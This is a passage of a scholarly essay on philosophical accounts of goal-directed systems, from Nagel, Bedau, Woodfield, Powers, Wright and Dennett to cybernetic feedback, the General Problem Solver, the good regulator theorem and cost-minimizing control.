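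The bowl of cream is a more specific difficulty, which an observer can partly address by asking what would end the crouching. The cat will probably wander off if someone visibly plugs the hole, but it will stay if someone quietly takes the cream out of the refrigerator. So the crouching depends on the mousehole and not on the cream, although the cat would take either a mouse or the cream. This test uses only behavior, and it separates goals that Scheffler's version did not distinguish. It can't separate every pair of goals, because a cat waiting for a mouse would respond in the same way as a cat waiting for whatever small animal lives in the hole.

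### The pendulum and Nagel's condition

The equilibrium problem, by contrast, is that the definitions include too much. Almost anything that settles into a steady state does so from various starting points and after various disturbances. Nagel admitted that without a further condition the label "goal-directed" would apply to "well nigh all processes" and so be superfluous.

Some philosophers would count the marble as goal-directed. Braithwaite and Nagel both accepted that plasticity and persistence come in degrees, so one could say that a marble has a goal to a very small degree and a homing torpedo to a large one. The marble does return to the bottom from only a narrow range of conditions, since it won't climb back into the bowl if someone takes it out. But the width of this range is a poor measure of goal-directedness. A boulder in a large valley rolls back toward the bottom from places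 kilometers apart, while a cheap thermostat fails to hold its temperature on the first really cold night.

Bedau (1992), in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives good reasons to reject the view that a persistent system has a goal only if people care where it ends up. There are surely species that nobody will ever discover, and they have goals that interest no one. Someone may also care very much that a marble gets back to the bottom of a bowl, but that doesn't give the marble a goal.

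Nagel therefore relied on an independence condition, which Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls "somewhat obscure". Woodfield challenged it by asking which variables were supposed to be independent. If they are the disturbance and the correction, the condition excludes the systems it was meant to pick out. In a healthy animal, the kidneys' activity matches the excess of water, and that match makes the system persistent.

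Nagel replied in 1977 that the variables must be independent apart from the connection the system itself creates. His example was the steam-engine governor. If the governor is not hitched to the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the governor's arms, because no law of nature ties one to the other. Hitching them together makes the arms follow the speed. In the marble's case, he thought, the laws of mechanics already connect the displacement with the restoring force.

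This reply depends on distinguishing laws of nature from facts about how someone built a thing. Nagel accepted that if the relation between arms and engine speed were itself a law of nature, the governed engine would no longer count as goal-directed. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, notes that the condition concerns *known* laws, and that Nagel accepted this as an honest admission about the state of science. In 1961 Nagel had already pointed out that people before Newton regarded falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed, because they thought each was heading for its natural place. He had also left open whether the line between systems with and without goals always has an objective basis.

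On Nagel's account, the discovery of a new physical law could mean that the engine no longer has a goal. This seems wrong, because the discovery would change nothing about how the engine runs. Nagel could have referred instead to the laws that actually hold, whether or not anyone knows them. We might then be mistaken about whether a system has a goal, but its having one would not depend on which laws we know.

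### What counts as feedback

A pendulum can be described as a feedback loop even though it has no sensor or motor, so requiring feedback is not as simple a way to exclude it as it seems. The pendulum's position determines the force on it, the force changes its velocity, and the velocity changes its position. An engineer can correctly draw this as a closed loop in which the effect opposes the displacement. As with the skydiver's equation, a margin of error then appears on paper where nothing measures one. Ashby noticed the problem in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He wrote that theorists wanted to use "feedback" whenever two parts affect each other, while people who built machines objected that they would then have to find feedback between the position and momentum of an ordinary pendulum.

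Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, complained that both sides in the long dispute over the 1943 paper had accepted the concept of feedback more or less intuitively and had not given it the critical attention it deserved. Taylor, Scheffler and others had attacked the paper's behaviorism and its use of the word "teleological". Apart from Taylor's footnote of 1950, the complaint is fair.

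Feedback can be defined more precisely by requiring a connection that can fail by itself. If someone cuts a thermostat's wire, the room, the furnace and the cold outside all remain, but the furnace stops responding to the room. A pendulum has no separate connection that someone could cut while leaving the string, the bob and gravity in place. Feedback in this sense is close to what Nagel's governor was meant to illustrate. It also brings back the 1943 paper's requirement that a purposeful object supply the energy for its own output. The furnace burns its own fuel, while the marble rolls back on the energy of the push that displaced it.

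The drawback is that an observer may have to open the machine to find the wire. Nagel refused to look inside because, he argued, people can tell which processes are goal-directed without ever seeing an internal program. He was objecting to the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that a process is goal-directed if such a program, for example a genetic one, controls it. Okasha answers that Nagel confuses the evidence for a goal with what makes something a goal, as Rosenblueth and Wiener did in their 1950 rule. Someone who prefers feedback to programs can give the same answer, but their definition is then no longer purely behavioral.

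Simon (1976), in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, returned to the cybernetic approach when, as he saw it, the subject had gone quiet. He quoted a remark by Russell Ackoff and Fred Emery that the silence seemed to be "scholarly collusion in agreeing not to raise embarrassing questions". Most writers on the subject, he wrote, had tried to show that science can replace words like "goal" with words that do not mention goals. He put Braithwaite, Nagel and Sommerhoff in this group, and named Charles Taylor and Larry Wright as notable exceptions. Falk (1981), in *Purpose, Feedback, and Evolution*, defended negative feedback as the right account of purposiveness against an argument of Richard Taylor's. Falk also explained, as the 1943 paper had not, why there are feedback systems that nobody built. Evolution produces them, though in his view evolution is neither a feedback system nor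 a process with a purpose.

### Bedau's pendulums

Bedau argued that no condition of this general type would work. He tried several readings of Nagel's idea of independence, and for nearly every one he described something that met the condition but had no goal.

If the condition is that at least two independent variables must govern the system, some pendulums meet it. Bedau hangs the bob from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, or hangs the pendulum from a balloon, so that gravity weakens slightly as the pendulum rises. Temperature and air pressure are independent of gravity. A stricter condition requires two independent *restoring* forces, as there are when both kidneys and muscles regulate the blood. Bedau then gives the pendulum a steel bob and puts a magnet underneath, so that gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back, but the pendulum has no more of a goal than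 before. Requiring the two forces to work in coordination excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the regulation of the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other.

Bedau argues that a system can have a complicated and indirect connection between disturbance and correction without being goal-directed. Robert Van Gulick had suggested something like this connection as a requirement. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob on a rubber band, hanging from the bob of another pendulum in a chamber without gravity, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall. The temperature in the chamber, and with it the length of the rubber band, depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

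Bedau gives a similar reply to Nagel's example of the governor. Unhitching the governor shows that the link between disturbance and correction depends on the engine's structure, and not just on the laws of nature. But the marble's return also depends on a structure, because if someone shatters the bowl, the marble no longer returns to its old place. The marble therefore passes Nagel's test.

These examples are persuasive against the idea that enough complexity gives a system a goal, but not against the narrower idea that goals depend on corrective feedback. None of the parts that Bedau adds to his pendulum responds to the bob's displacement by correcting it. Traffic on the bridge changes the length of the rubber band regardless of where the bob is. Suppose someone instead adds a camera that tracks the bob and switches on a magnet to the left or the right, whichever will bring it back. The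 magnets could take any setting for any position of the bob, but the camera selects the one that corrects the displacement. This device is a servomechanism, and it is much less strange to say that its goal is to hold the bob still.

The shattered bowl has a similar weakness. When a governor is unhitched from its engine, its arms can still spread to any width while the engine runs at any speed, so the two variables still exist and become independent. When the bowl shatters, there is no longer a force toward the bottom, so that variable no longer exists. Bedau mentions in one note that he gives a more general argument elsewhere, based on what he calls pseudo-goal systems, and in another that his conclusions also apply to definitions by negative feedback. But the pendulum examples don't show this.

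### Must a goal be good?

Bedau himself argues that an equilibrium system is not directed to a goal when its behavior benefits nothing. The pendulum's return to rest benefits nothing, whereas a woodpecker's search for grubs benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine.

Bedau tests this by adding value to the marble without changing how it moves. In one example, a creature keeps its balance with an organ in which a marble-like body rests in a bowl-like one. In another, people put a marble in a bowl to find out how steady the surface beneath it is. In both cases the marble rolls as before, but now it has a function and belongs to a system with a goal. Bedau argues that belonging to a larger and more complicated system would not be enough to have this effect, because a solar system can be very complicated and contain simple equilibrium systems without having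 any goal.

The test may show something about functions instead of goals. A coat peg has the function of holding up coats, but nobody thinks it has that goal. Similarly, the marble in the balance organ contributes to what the creature is doing, but the creature is the one that keeps its balance, by shifting its weight when the ground tilts. By Nagel's standard, the creature would be goal-directed whatever its balance organ was made of. The solar system fails that standard because its parts don't compensate for one another in the way Nagel described. So the balance organ doesn't require anyone to give up Nagel's account.

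Goals that benefit nobody are a further obstacle. The torpedo with crossed wires, which steers away from every ship, is useless to the navy that built it and has no welfare of its own. Bedau grants in a note that a system with a goal need not actually be of value. It may be enough that an appropriate person believed or intended it to be. This covers many faulty machines, but it makes their goals depend on what somebody believed or intended, which Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel had designed their definitions to avoid. Bedau also says in the note that value is necessary for a goal but not sufficient, so even if he is right, a definition of goal-directed systems still needs further conditions.

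Bedau also considers an objection based on the view, held by many people, that science describes facts and values are only our feelings about them. On that view, a goal that involves value is not a scientific matter. Bedau replies that he doesn't mean moral value. Water is good for a plant in the sense that it makes the plant better off, and a botanist can find out by experiment whether a plant is flourishing. A 2025 account by Hill and others, concerned with survival goals such as supplying nutrition to the body's tissues, similarly names normativity and action as the two key features of goal-directed activity.

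The harder objection is that the account is circular, since many philosophers explain what is good for a thing by its natural end. Bedau answers that one can explain the good in other ways, and that even if the two ideas depend on each other, an account of how they fit together can still be informative. That is true of many pairs of ideas, but his account has to tell a woodpecker from a pendulum, so it must say which things can be better or worse off. He contrasts a plant with the whirlpool in a draining bath. Both need water to keep going, but water is good only for the plant, because only the plant has interests. He says that explaining why would take a theory of value, which he does not offer. The obvious explanation is that a plant sends its roots toward water and closes its pores in a drought, whereas the whirlpool does nothing to keep itself supplied. If that is why the plant has interests,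 Bedau's account relies on the kind of difference in behavior that Sommerhoff and Nagel were trying to define.

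## Placing purpose inside the system or in its history

Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel recognized goals by what a system does and would do, and their definitions worked worst for goals the system never reaches. Suppose a torpedo is homing on the noise of a ship's engines when the ship sinks. With no noise to follow, the torpedo circles until its fuel runs out. Cases like this led a number of writers to conclude that outward behavior alone doesn't determine a system's goal, though they disagreed about what else does.

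### Having a purpose and serving one

In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas published a critique of cybernetics based on the difference between having a purpose and serving one. A hammer serves a purpose, and the carpenter who swings it has one. In Jonas's view, feedback helps a machine serve a purpose better but doesn't give it a purpose of its own.

Sachs (2022), in *Naturalized Teleology*, a draft paper on the dispute, describes how Jonas applied this to the torpedo. If a human pilot steers it from inside, the purpose belongs to the pilot, and the torpedo is the instrument. If the pilot is replaced by a regulator that connects the sensors to the rudder, the regulator has no purpose, because it is one more mechanical part. Jonas argued that it would be strange if the torpedo as a whole acquired a purpose through the exchange.

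Rosenblueth and Wiener had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same replacement of a human by a mechanism in their driverless car. The replacement therefore proves little unless Jonas can say what is lost when the torpedo no longer has a pilot. His answer was need, or concern. A living body survives only by taking in food and air, and it can fail to get them. An animal acts on what it senses because something matters to it. Jonas thought that a feedback loop was at best a necessary condition for this.

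Grey Walter's tortoise is a good test of the idea because it returned to its hutch when its battery ran low, and so seemed to act on a need. But a tortoise with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a year and run again once somebody charges it, whereas a cat that starves to death cannot be revived. The cat's body depends on its success in finding food, while the tortoise's shell and motors remain intact even if it fails to recharge. The 1943 classification does not account for this difference.

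Jonas went further, arguing that science could never explain need. He thought an observer who knew all of physics would see an organism as a passing arrangement of particles, and that we know better only because we are alive ourselves. Sachs accepts the point about torpedoes but rejects this one. He draws on recent theoretical biology by Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and others, who describe an organism as a set of structures that maintain one another by channeling flows of matter and energy. For example, the heart pumps blood through the vessels, and the blood keeps the heart and vessels alive. An organism needs whatever keeps this circle going. The explanation is as circular as a feedback loop, but the parts of an organism sustain each other's existence, while a torpedo's rudder does nothing to build or repair its motor.

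But a creature's goals can differ from its needs. A Pacific salmon swims upriver to spawn and dies soon afterwards, so its goal does nothing for its own survival. The torpedo with crossed wires had no needs, but it still avoided ships. Jonas explains why some goals matter to whoever has them, but he would need a further argument to show that only these count as goals.

### Goals as the content of inner states

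In *Teleology* (1976), Woodfield also separated goals from needs. Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira, who reviewed the book in Portuguese, report his example of a calf with a genetic defect that makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats. Sucking the tail does the calf no good, but it is still what the calf is trying to do. The example also counts against Bedau's view that a goal must involve something good, unless the calf's mistaken appetite is enough to provide that good.

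Woodfield held that the goal is what an inner state is about. He called this the traditional view and claimed no originality for it. Richard Taylor's account, based on desire and belief, is similar. On Woodfield's view, "Peter took an antibiotic in order to cure his flu" means at least that he took it because he wanted to cure his flu and believed the antibiotic would help. Woodfield added further conditions to deal with counterexamples. The desire and belief must start and sustain a desire to take the antibiotic, and that desire, together with a belief that the moment is right, must produce an inner state that controls the act of taking it.

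The additions exclude the boy who shakes the apple tree by trembling, since no state of his controls the shaking. They also bring back the word "control". On this account, having a goal is a matter of desire and belief, but acting on it requires something like the steering the 1943 paper described.

Woodfield therefore gave feedback a more limited role. According to Quilici Gonzales and colleagues, he held that feedback explains how a system reaches a goal, but that this explanation presupposes we know what it is to have one. He borrowed Larry Wright's example of a fish thrashing about in a net. The fish is trying to escape, though information from its senses doesn't control every movement. He suspected that we read the builder's purpose into the thermostat, much as Ducasse had said we read a human purpose into the water tank.

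The main advantage of inner states is that they can be about things that don't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with a contrast it traces to Franz Brentano and Roderick Chisholm. If Andrew kisses Kate, both of them must exist, but Billy can love Santa. Similarly, a signal must come from something that exists, while a desire can be for something that doesn't. The cat at the empty mousehole can therefore want a mouse rather than cream, even though no mouse is there.

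Quilici Gonzales and colleagues accept the analysis but object that desire and belief may be as puzzling as the purposive behavior they are supposed to explain. This objection matters most for machines and simple animals. Woodfield allowed that states analogous to desires and beliefs could also produce purposive behavior, so he did not restrict goals to creatures with minds, but his account then needs a way to tell which states are analogous. The philosopher Fred Adams proposed in 1979 that the position of a thermostat's dial represents its target temperature. Tugby, in *Teleology*, sets out the reply that this is only a metaphor, since a thermostat seems far too simple to represent anything to itself. The proposal may also be circular, because the idea of one thing being *about* another may itself depend on purpose.

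Lowell Nissen argued in *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology* that not all goals are desired. He also objected to the closing claim of Woodfield's book, that to explain something teleologically is to say that it happens because it is good or because somebody thinks it is. "Good" means *desired* when the subject is a person's purpose and *beneficial* when it is the function of a heart, so the one word covers two different explanations.

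### Goals as values that a system defends

William T. Powers, an American physicist and engineer, proposed an inner state that an experimenter could measure. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), he argued that organisms act to keep what they sense close to reference values inside them. He wrote in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), "Another name for a natural reference signal is purpose."

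He thought Wiener had helped to mislead psychologists on this point. Wiener's standard diagram of a control system has an arrow marked "input" coming in from outside. Psychologists took it for a stimulus, but it stands for the reference value, which engineers put outside the system because people will set it. A person's reference values can't be set from outside in this way. As *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* points out, a car's cruise control has buttons for "faster" and "slower", but a human driver can only see a sign or hear a request, and may speed up to annoy a passenger who has asked him to slow down.

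A second consequence is that a control system controls its input, while its output varies with outside disturbances. A cruise control holds steady the speed it senses. It can't detect a hill, a headwind or a trailer, but nobody can predict how much fuel it will use without knowing about them.

In Powers's basic experiment, a person held a short bar of light, the cursor, level with a mark on a screen by moving a handle. A computer added a slowly changing random disturbance that the person couldn't see:

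cursor = handle + disturbance

To keep the cursor at a reference value r, the person has to make the handle equal to r − disturbance. People did this almost perfectly. The estimated gain around the loop, which measures the strength of the correction, was at least 30. At a gain of 30, a disturbance moves the cursor only 1/31 as far as it would if the person did nothing. The delayed hand in the worked example went out of control once the gain passed 1, but this loop can stay stable at a gain of 30 because the handle moves only part of the way at each step. In a step-by-step version of the loop with that gain, the swings die out as long as the handle covers less than 2/31, or about 6 percent, of the remaining distance each time.

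When asked to hold the cursor in "some other position", people chose one and held it there just as well. The harder case is the one in which an observer doesn't know what the person is trying to hold steady. Powers put four cursors side by side, each with its own disturbance. One handle moved all four at once, pushing the first and third in the opposite direction to the second and fourth. The subject picked one to keep still. To find out which, an experimenter can go through these steps:

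1. Guess a variable that the person might be controlling, such as the height of the second cursor.
2. Work out how much it would move if nobody were defending it. If the handle and the disturbance moved independently, each with a typical swing of 10 units, their variances would add and the cursor's typical swing would be about 14 (the square root of 200).
3. Disturb the variable and measure how much it really moves. If it moves about as much as expected, the guess is wrong and the experimenter tries another variable. If it moves far less, something is opposing the disturbance.
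4. Check that the person's own action is doing this. For a controlled cursor, the handle's movement is a mirror image of the disturbance.
5. Stop the person from sensing the variable. When the experimenter covered the chosen cursor with a strip of cardboard, control of it broke down. Covering any of the others made no difference.
6. Read off the reference value, which is where the variable stays when no disturbance is acting.

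The guess in the first step can involve more than one cursor. Powers counted 16 things that a subject could hold constant with the one handle, including the gap between two cursors and the alignment of three in a straight line. Two cursors might move all over the screen while the subject kept them level with each other.

An ordinary experiment could easily miss that the subject was controlling the cursor. The cursor's position had almost no correlation with the handle's, usually below 0.1, so a psychologist looking for the stimulus behind the behavior would have ruled it out. The handle's correlation with the disturbance, which the subject couldn't see, was above 0.99. Even from that relation, a psychologist could learn little about the person. When the computer altered how the handle affected the cursor, the curve relating the handle to the disturbance changed to match, because the subject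 was still moving the handle as needed to keep the cursor in place.

The fifth step also answers the equilibrium problem better than Nagel's independence condition does. A marble in a bowl resists small pushes, so it might pass the third step. But it doesn't return by sensing its own position, so there is nothing to cover up.

Powers's test, like the tests on the car that follows a runner, works only if the experimenter first thinks of the right variable. The experimenter must also be able to disturb that variable. The cat at the empty mousehole presumably has a reference value for catching a mouse and a large, lasting error, but without a mouse there is nothing to disturb. Under Powers's theory the cat can have a goal, but his method can't confirm it until a mouse is present. The origin of reference values also needs explaining. Powers thought that higher control systems set the values for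 lower ones, as the aim of arriving on time sets a driver's speed, but this chain has to end somewhere, so the highest values need some other explanation.

### Behavior that occurs because of its results

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Taylor of the 1950 exchange) placed purpose in the form of the laws that explain behavior. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), he argued that behavior is purposive when it is governed by a law under which an action occurs whenever the situation requires it for a goal. An animal governed by such a law jumps when it must jump to reach food and digs when it must dig. The goal has no effect before it exists, because "jumping is required" is a fact about the present situation. Charles Taylor thought experiments should settle whether animals really obeyed such laws or only laws connecting stimulus with response.

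Woodfield offered the pendulum as a counterexample. Whenever the bob is to one side, it makes the movement required to restore equilibrium, so it appears to obey a law of the right form. The physiologist Denis Noble objected in 1967 that an animal can jump when jumping is required only if some detectable feature of the situation triggers the jump. A second law, linking that feature to jumping, will then predict the same behavior without reference to the goal.

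Larry Wright's version, which he developed between 1972 and 1976, deals with the pendulum. On his definition, a system does B for the sake of G if two things are true:

1. B tends to bring about G.
2. B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G.

The pendulum meets the first condition, because swinging down does eventually lead to rest, but it fails the second, because that isn't why it swings down. Perry had proposed much the same requirement in 1917.

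The definition doesn't require anything to picture the goal. The fish thrashes because thrashing tends to free fish, even if this net will hold. That explanation can depend on past events. Ancestors of the fish that thrashed got away more often and left more offspring. Similarly, an animal may repeat a movement that once got it food, and engineers keep a circuit that gave them hits. Wright analyzed biological functions in a similar way. On his analysis, a heart is there because it pumps blood. This approach fits Ducasse's squirrel, which hoards nuts because hoarding got earlier squirrels through the cold, though it has no beliefs about next winter.

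But a thing can occur because of its result without having that result as a goal. Bedau describes a stick that floats against a rock in a stream and is pinned there by the backwash it creates. The stick stays there because its position keeps producing the backwash that holds it in place, but it isn't trying to do anything.

Wright's "because" also leaves open whether a goal depends on a system's history or on how the system works now. Suppose that parts in a scrapyard happened to fall together into an exact copy of a homing torpedo. It would chase ships as well as the original, but nobody selected its circuits for doing so. If goals depend on history, the copy has none. If it is enough that the copy turns whichever way will bring it closer to a ship, then it has a goal, but history no longer matters and Wright's account is close to Sommerhoff's. The alchemist is a problem on either reading,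 because nothing he does has ever tended to turn lead into gold. To explain his goal, we seem to need to appeal to his beliefs, as Woodfield does.

### Dennett and the view from outside

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to search for a special inner fact. In essays from 1971 onward, he distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one uses the system's physical state and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, one asks what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do what makes sense given those beliefs and wants. A person playing against a chess computer has to take the intentional stance in practice, because tracing the circuits would take far too long.

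On Dennett's view, a system has goals if this third strategy reliably predicts what it does, and no deeper fact about its insides is needed. He accepted that a thermostat qualifies. We can say it believes the room is too cold, wants it warmer, and believes that turning on the boiler will help. By contrast, saying that a lectern wants to stay exactly where it is and believes it is already there tells us nothing about the lectern that we didn't know before.

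Dennett also used the thermostat to show how little its goal amounts to. The same device could regulate the water in a tank if connected to a float and a valve, or the speed of a train if connected differently, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. But suppose it also had an eye that could recognize shivering people, an ear for complaints, and a way to order fuel. As such connections multiply, the device would suit fewer and fewer other situations, until it makes sense to say that its states are about the temperature of the particular room it is in. He thought that the thermostat differs from us only in degree, though the degree is enormous.

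Critics say that this makes goals depend on whoever is doing the predicting. An observer who could calculate the movement of every particle would not need the intentional stance, but we would still have goals. Dennett replied that such an observer would miss patterns that are real but visible only from the intentional stance. If a man calls his stockbroker to buy shares, the observer could predict every finger movement without seeing that a letter with the same order would have had the same effect on the market.

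Ned Block raised a harder objection in 1981. He imagined a machine that carries on a conversation by looking up each reply in an impossibly large table. It would answer as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it plainly had no intelligence. If he is right, how a system produces its behavior matters too. Even so, Dennett's criterion has appealed to people who want to compare systems, and some have turned it into numerical measures.

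### Direction from a larger structure

McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, also look outside the system, but to its physical surroundings rather than an observer. Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, and Gunnar Babcock, a philosopher of biology at Cornell, call their view field theory. On this view, a goal-directed thing sits inside a larger structure, or field, that guides it wherever it goes. In their example of a torpedo, the noise of the ship fills the water around it. The torpedo can therefore start from anywhere within earshot, which explains its plasticity, and can find its course again after a disturbance, which explains its persistence.

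A dung beetle has to roll its ball away from the pile in a straight line, or other beetles may steal it, and at night it steers by the Milky Way. A cell in an embryo has no information of its own about where it is, but chemical gradients that run through the whole embryo direct it. These gradients are outside the cell but inside the embryo, so McShea and Babcock find it unhelpful to ask whether purpose is internal or external without saying internal to what.

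They also accept that a marble in a bowl is goal-directed, guided by gravity, and that a hurricane over a warm sea is too, though to a far smaller degree than a beetle, which has many guiding structures nested inside it. They see this as an advantage because it lets biologists ask how goal-directedness increased as life began, but anyone who takes the equilibrium problem seriously will consider it a drawback.

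The torpedo with crossed wires is a worse problem. It travels through the same sound as a normal torpedo but turns the other way, so the sound alone doesn't determine which way is toward the goal. McShea and Babcock say that a sunflower's inner mechanisms carry out the turning, while the information about which way to turn comes from the sun. But the sunlight carries information only about where the sun is, and whether the plant turns toward it or away depends on the plant.

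### The torpedo after the ship has gone

On Jonas's account, the torpedo never had a purpose, so nothing about it changes when the ship sinks. The sailors who fired it do have a purpose, and they keep it until they learn that the ship has sunk.

McShea and Babcock's reasoning implies that the torpedo is no longer directed at a ship. They say that a bacterium recovers from being knocked off course only while it remains in the food gradient, and the torpedo has lost its equivalent of that gradient. It may still hold its depth, because water pressure still guides it. Charles Taylor's law no longer applies, since no movement is required for a hit when a hit is impossible. Wright can say that the torpedo is still after a ship if its designers made it circle when it hears nothing because circling often finds a lost target again. He has to mean circling in general, since this particular circling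 cannot succeed.

For Woodfield, whether a torpedo has a goal depends on what it contains. A simple torpedo probably never had a goal, only a function that we mistake for one. A torpedo that stored a recording of one ship's engines and compared every sound with it would have something more like a desire with a content, and it could go on looking for that ship after it had sunk.

In Powers's theory, two torpedoes that follow a ship in the same way can control different things, and the difference can't be seen during the chase. Suppose one torpedo has a microphone on each side and steers to keep the sound equally loud at both. In silence the two are equal, so it has no error to correct and runs straight on. The other steers to keep the total loudness above a set level. Silence is a large error for this torpedo, so it keeps turning and searching.

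Someone who takes Dennett's stance can treat the second torpedo as wanting to hit a ship and believing that one is near, and correctly predict that it will turn toward the next engine it hears. But treating it as wanting only noise gives the same prediction. The torpedo will attack a buoy that plays a recording of engines, and because its only sense is a microphone, there may be no fact about whether it has been fooled. A torpedo that could also detect a steel hull might hear the buoy and pass it by, and then it would be reasonable to say that it had been after a ship.

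## From feedback to the agents and optimizers of artificial intelligence

Critics and defenders of the 1943 paper mostly asked how an observer could tell what a system's goal was. People who build machines must instead give them a goal in a form the machines can use. In the 1943 paper, that form was a final state and a signal that depended on the distance from it. Over the following decades, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) turned to written descriptions of the wanted result, and then to functions that score every possible result. Some of them acknowledged borrowing from the theory of feedback, while the work of others only resembles it.

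### A factory, a nail and a dead battery

Herbert Simon (not the Simon who wrote about goal-directedness in 1976) was an economist and political scientist who later helped to found AI. In 1952 he published "On the Application of Servomechanism Theory in the Study of Production Control", which treated a factory's stock of a product much as an engineer treats the temperature of a room. Customers' orders disturb the stock, and the gap between the actual and the desired amount sets the rate of production. Goods take time to make, so the correction arrives late, and if a manager reacts too strongly to a shortage, the stock will swing between shortage and glut like the delayed hand. Simon drew on the engineers' theory, as Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had, so his article doesn't show that he got the idea from them.

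In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), the psychologists George Miller and Eugene Galanter and the neuroscientist Karl Pribram replaced the reflex with a feedback loop as the basic unit of behavior. They called it TOTE, for "test, operate, test, exit". A man hammering a nail checks whether the head sticks up, strikes it if it does, and repeats this until the head is flush with the wood. The three made their borrowing from cybernetics explicit by calling the idea that the nervous system consists of such loops "the cybernetic hypothesis". They also loosened the idea of feedback, since the test only has to detect that the head sticks up, not measure how far. One unit can contain others, as when each strike consists of raising the hammer until it is up and then lowering it until it lands.

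Today's AI agents often work in a similar way. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes systems that call software tools, revise their plans, check their progress against a goal and continue until a task counts as complete. A program that edits code, runs the tests and edits again until they pass is almost a literal TOTE. The resemblance may be a coincidence, because trying again after a failed test is an obvious thing to do.

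Simon's own later work with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw moved further from the servomechanism. Their General Problem Solver, a program they began in 1957, worked by reducing differences:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and pick out the most important difference.
2. Look up an operation that reduces differences of that kind.
3. Carry out the operation. If something prevents it, make removing the obstacle a new goal and start again from the first step.

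Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance, but the car won't start. It needs a new battery, and a repair shop has batteries, so the parent now has to contact the shop.

The "difference" plays the part of the error in a feedback loop, but it is a kind of thing, such as distance or a missing battery, rather than a quantity that shrinks step by step. The program also worked on descriptions, so it could plan a whole solution before anything happened in the world. No signal had to come from the goal, which answers the missing-goal problem. George Ernst and Newell (1969) gave a later version the puzzle of the seven bridges of Königsberg, which asks for a walk that crosses each bridge exactly once. Euler had proved in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists, but what the program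 was looking for is still clear, because it stored a description of the walk.

Cybernetics influenced the General Problem Solver less than the program's similarity to a feedback loop suggests. Newell and Simon counted cybernetics among the influences on their work, but they drew the program's method largely from recordings of students who talked aloud while solving logic problems.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

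Ashby's late theorem is the best-known attempt to show that successful control requires knowledge. Roger Conant and Ashby published it in 1970 under the title "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". In their setup, disturbances affect both a system S and a regulator R, and the states of S and R together determine an outcome Z. This is close to Sommerhoff's arrangement, in which one earlier variable influences both the response and the surroundings. A regulator is good if the outcome varies as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measured the variation by its entropy,

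H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

Suppose that S is the weather, R is a heater's setting and Z is the room's temperature, and that on cold days the regulator sometimes picks a setting that leaves the room at 20 degrees and sometimes one that leaves it at 17. If 20 is already the more common outcome overall, always choosing the setting that gives 20 on cold days makes the outcomes less varied. So the best regulator produces only one outcome for each kind of weather. If two settings produce the same outcome, the regulator could choose between them at random without making the outcomes more varied, but Conant and Ashby set this aside as needless complexity. The simplest of the best regulators pairs each state of the weather with exactly one setting, and "model" in the theorem means only this pairing.

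The result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. If a house is so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees with the heater off, the best regulator keeps the heater off in every kind of weather, so a broken heater counts as a model of the weather. The measure of regulation also ignores which outcome occurs, so a regulator that always leaves the room at 35 degrees is as good as one that always leaves it at 20. The proof does not require the regulator to predict or remember anything, since it assumes that the regulator R can respond to the state of the system S.

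In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025), Alicea, Hough and colleagues want to use the good regulator theorem to understand the "world models" of AI systems, their inner representations of their surroundings. They take the theorem to mean that a good regulator must contain a good approximation of the system it regulates, and that the two correspond one-to-one. The theorem establishes neither claim. The internal model principle of Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham (1976), which Alicea and colleagues also mention, is a stronger result. It concerns controllers that must bring the error to exactly zero and still do so when parts of the system change slightly. Such a controller has to contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. For example, a cruise control that holds its speed exactly on a steady hill needs a running total of past errors.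 Once the error is zero, that total stays constant, as the slope does.

### From distance to cost

The worked example of the hand shows how engineers turned a goal state into an objective. Wiener and Bigelow had already chosen their predictor to minimize the mean squared error. In the 1950s and 1960s, Richard Bellman, Rudolf Kalman and others applied the same approach to whole courses of action. The engineer specifies how bad each result would be and works out the best correction from that, instead of choosing the correction's strength directly.

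Suppose the hand is e centimeters from the glass and moves u centimeters toward it, and let each step cost

cost = e² + 2u²

The first term penalizes distance and the second penalizes effort. Suppose the total cost of all remaining steps is P·e² for some positive P. The best movement u then minimizes e² + 2u² + P(e − u)², which gives u = Pe/(P + 2). Substituting this u into the sum gives P·e² only if P = 2, so the best movement is always half the remaining distance, as in the loop with k = 0.5.

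An observer can therefore describe the same hand as a feedback loop or as something that minimizes a cost. The two descriptions predict its movements equally well, but the hand does not add up any costs.

In 1964 Kalman asked the reverse question, when a given feedback rule is the best one for some cost of this kind. Some rules aren't the best for any such cost. Whatever nonnegative weight replaces the 2, the best k is never greater than 1. The hand with k = 1.5 does settle on the glass, but its first move is 15 centimeters and overshoots by 5. A move of 10 centimeters would have reached the glass with less effort, so the hand can't be minimizing any combination of distance and effort.

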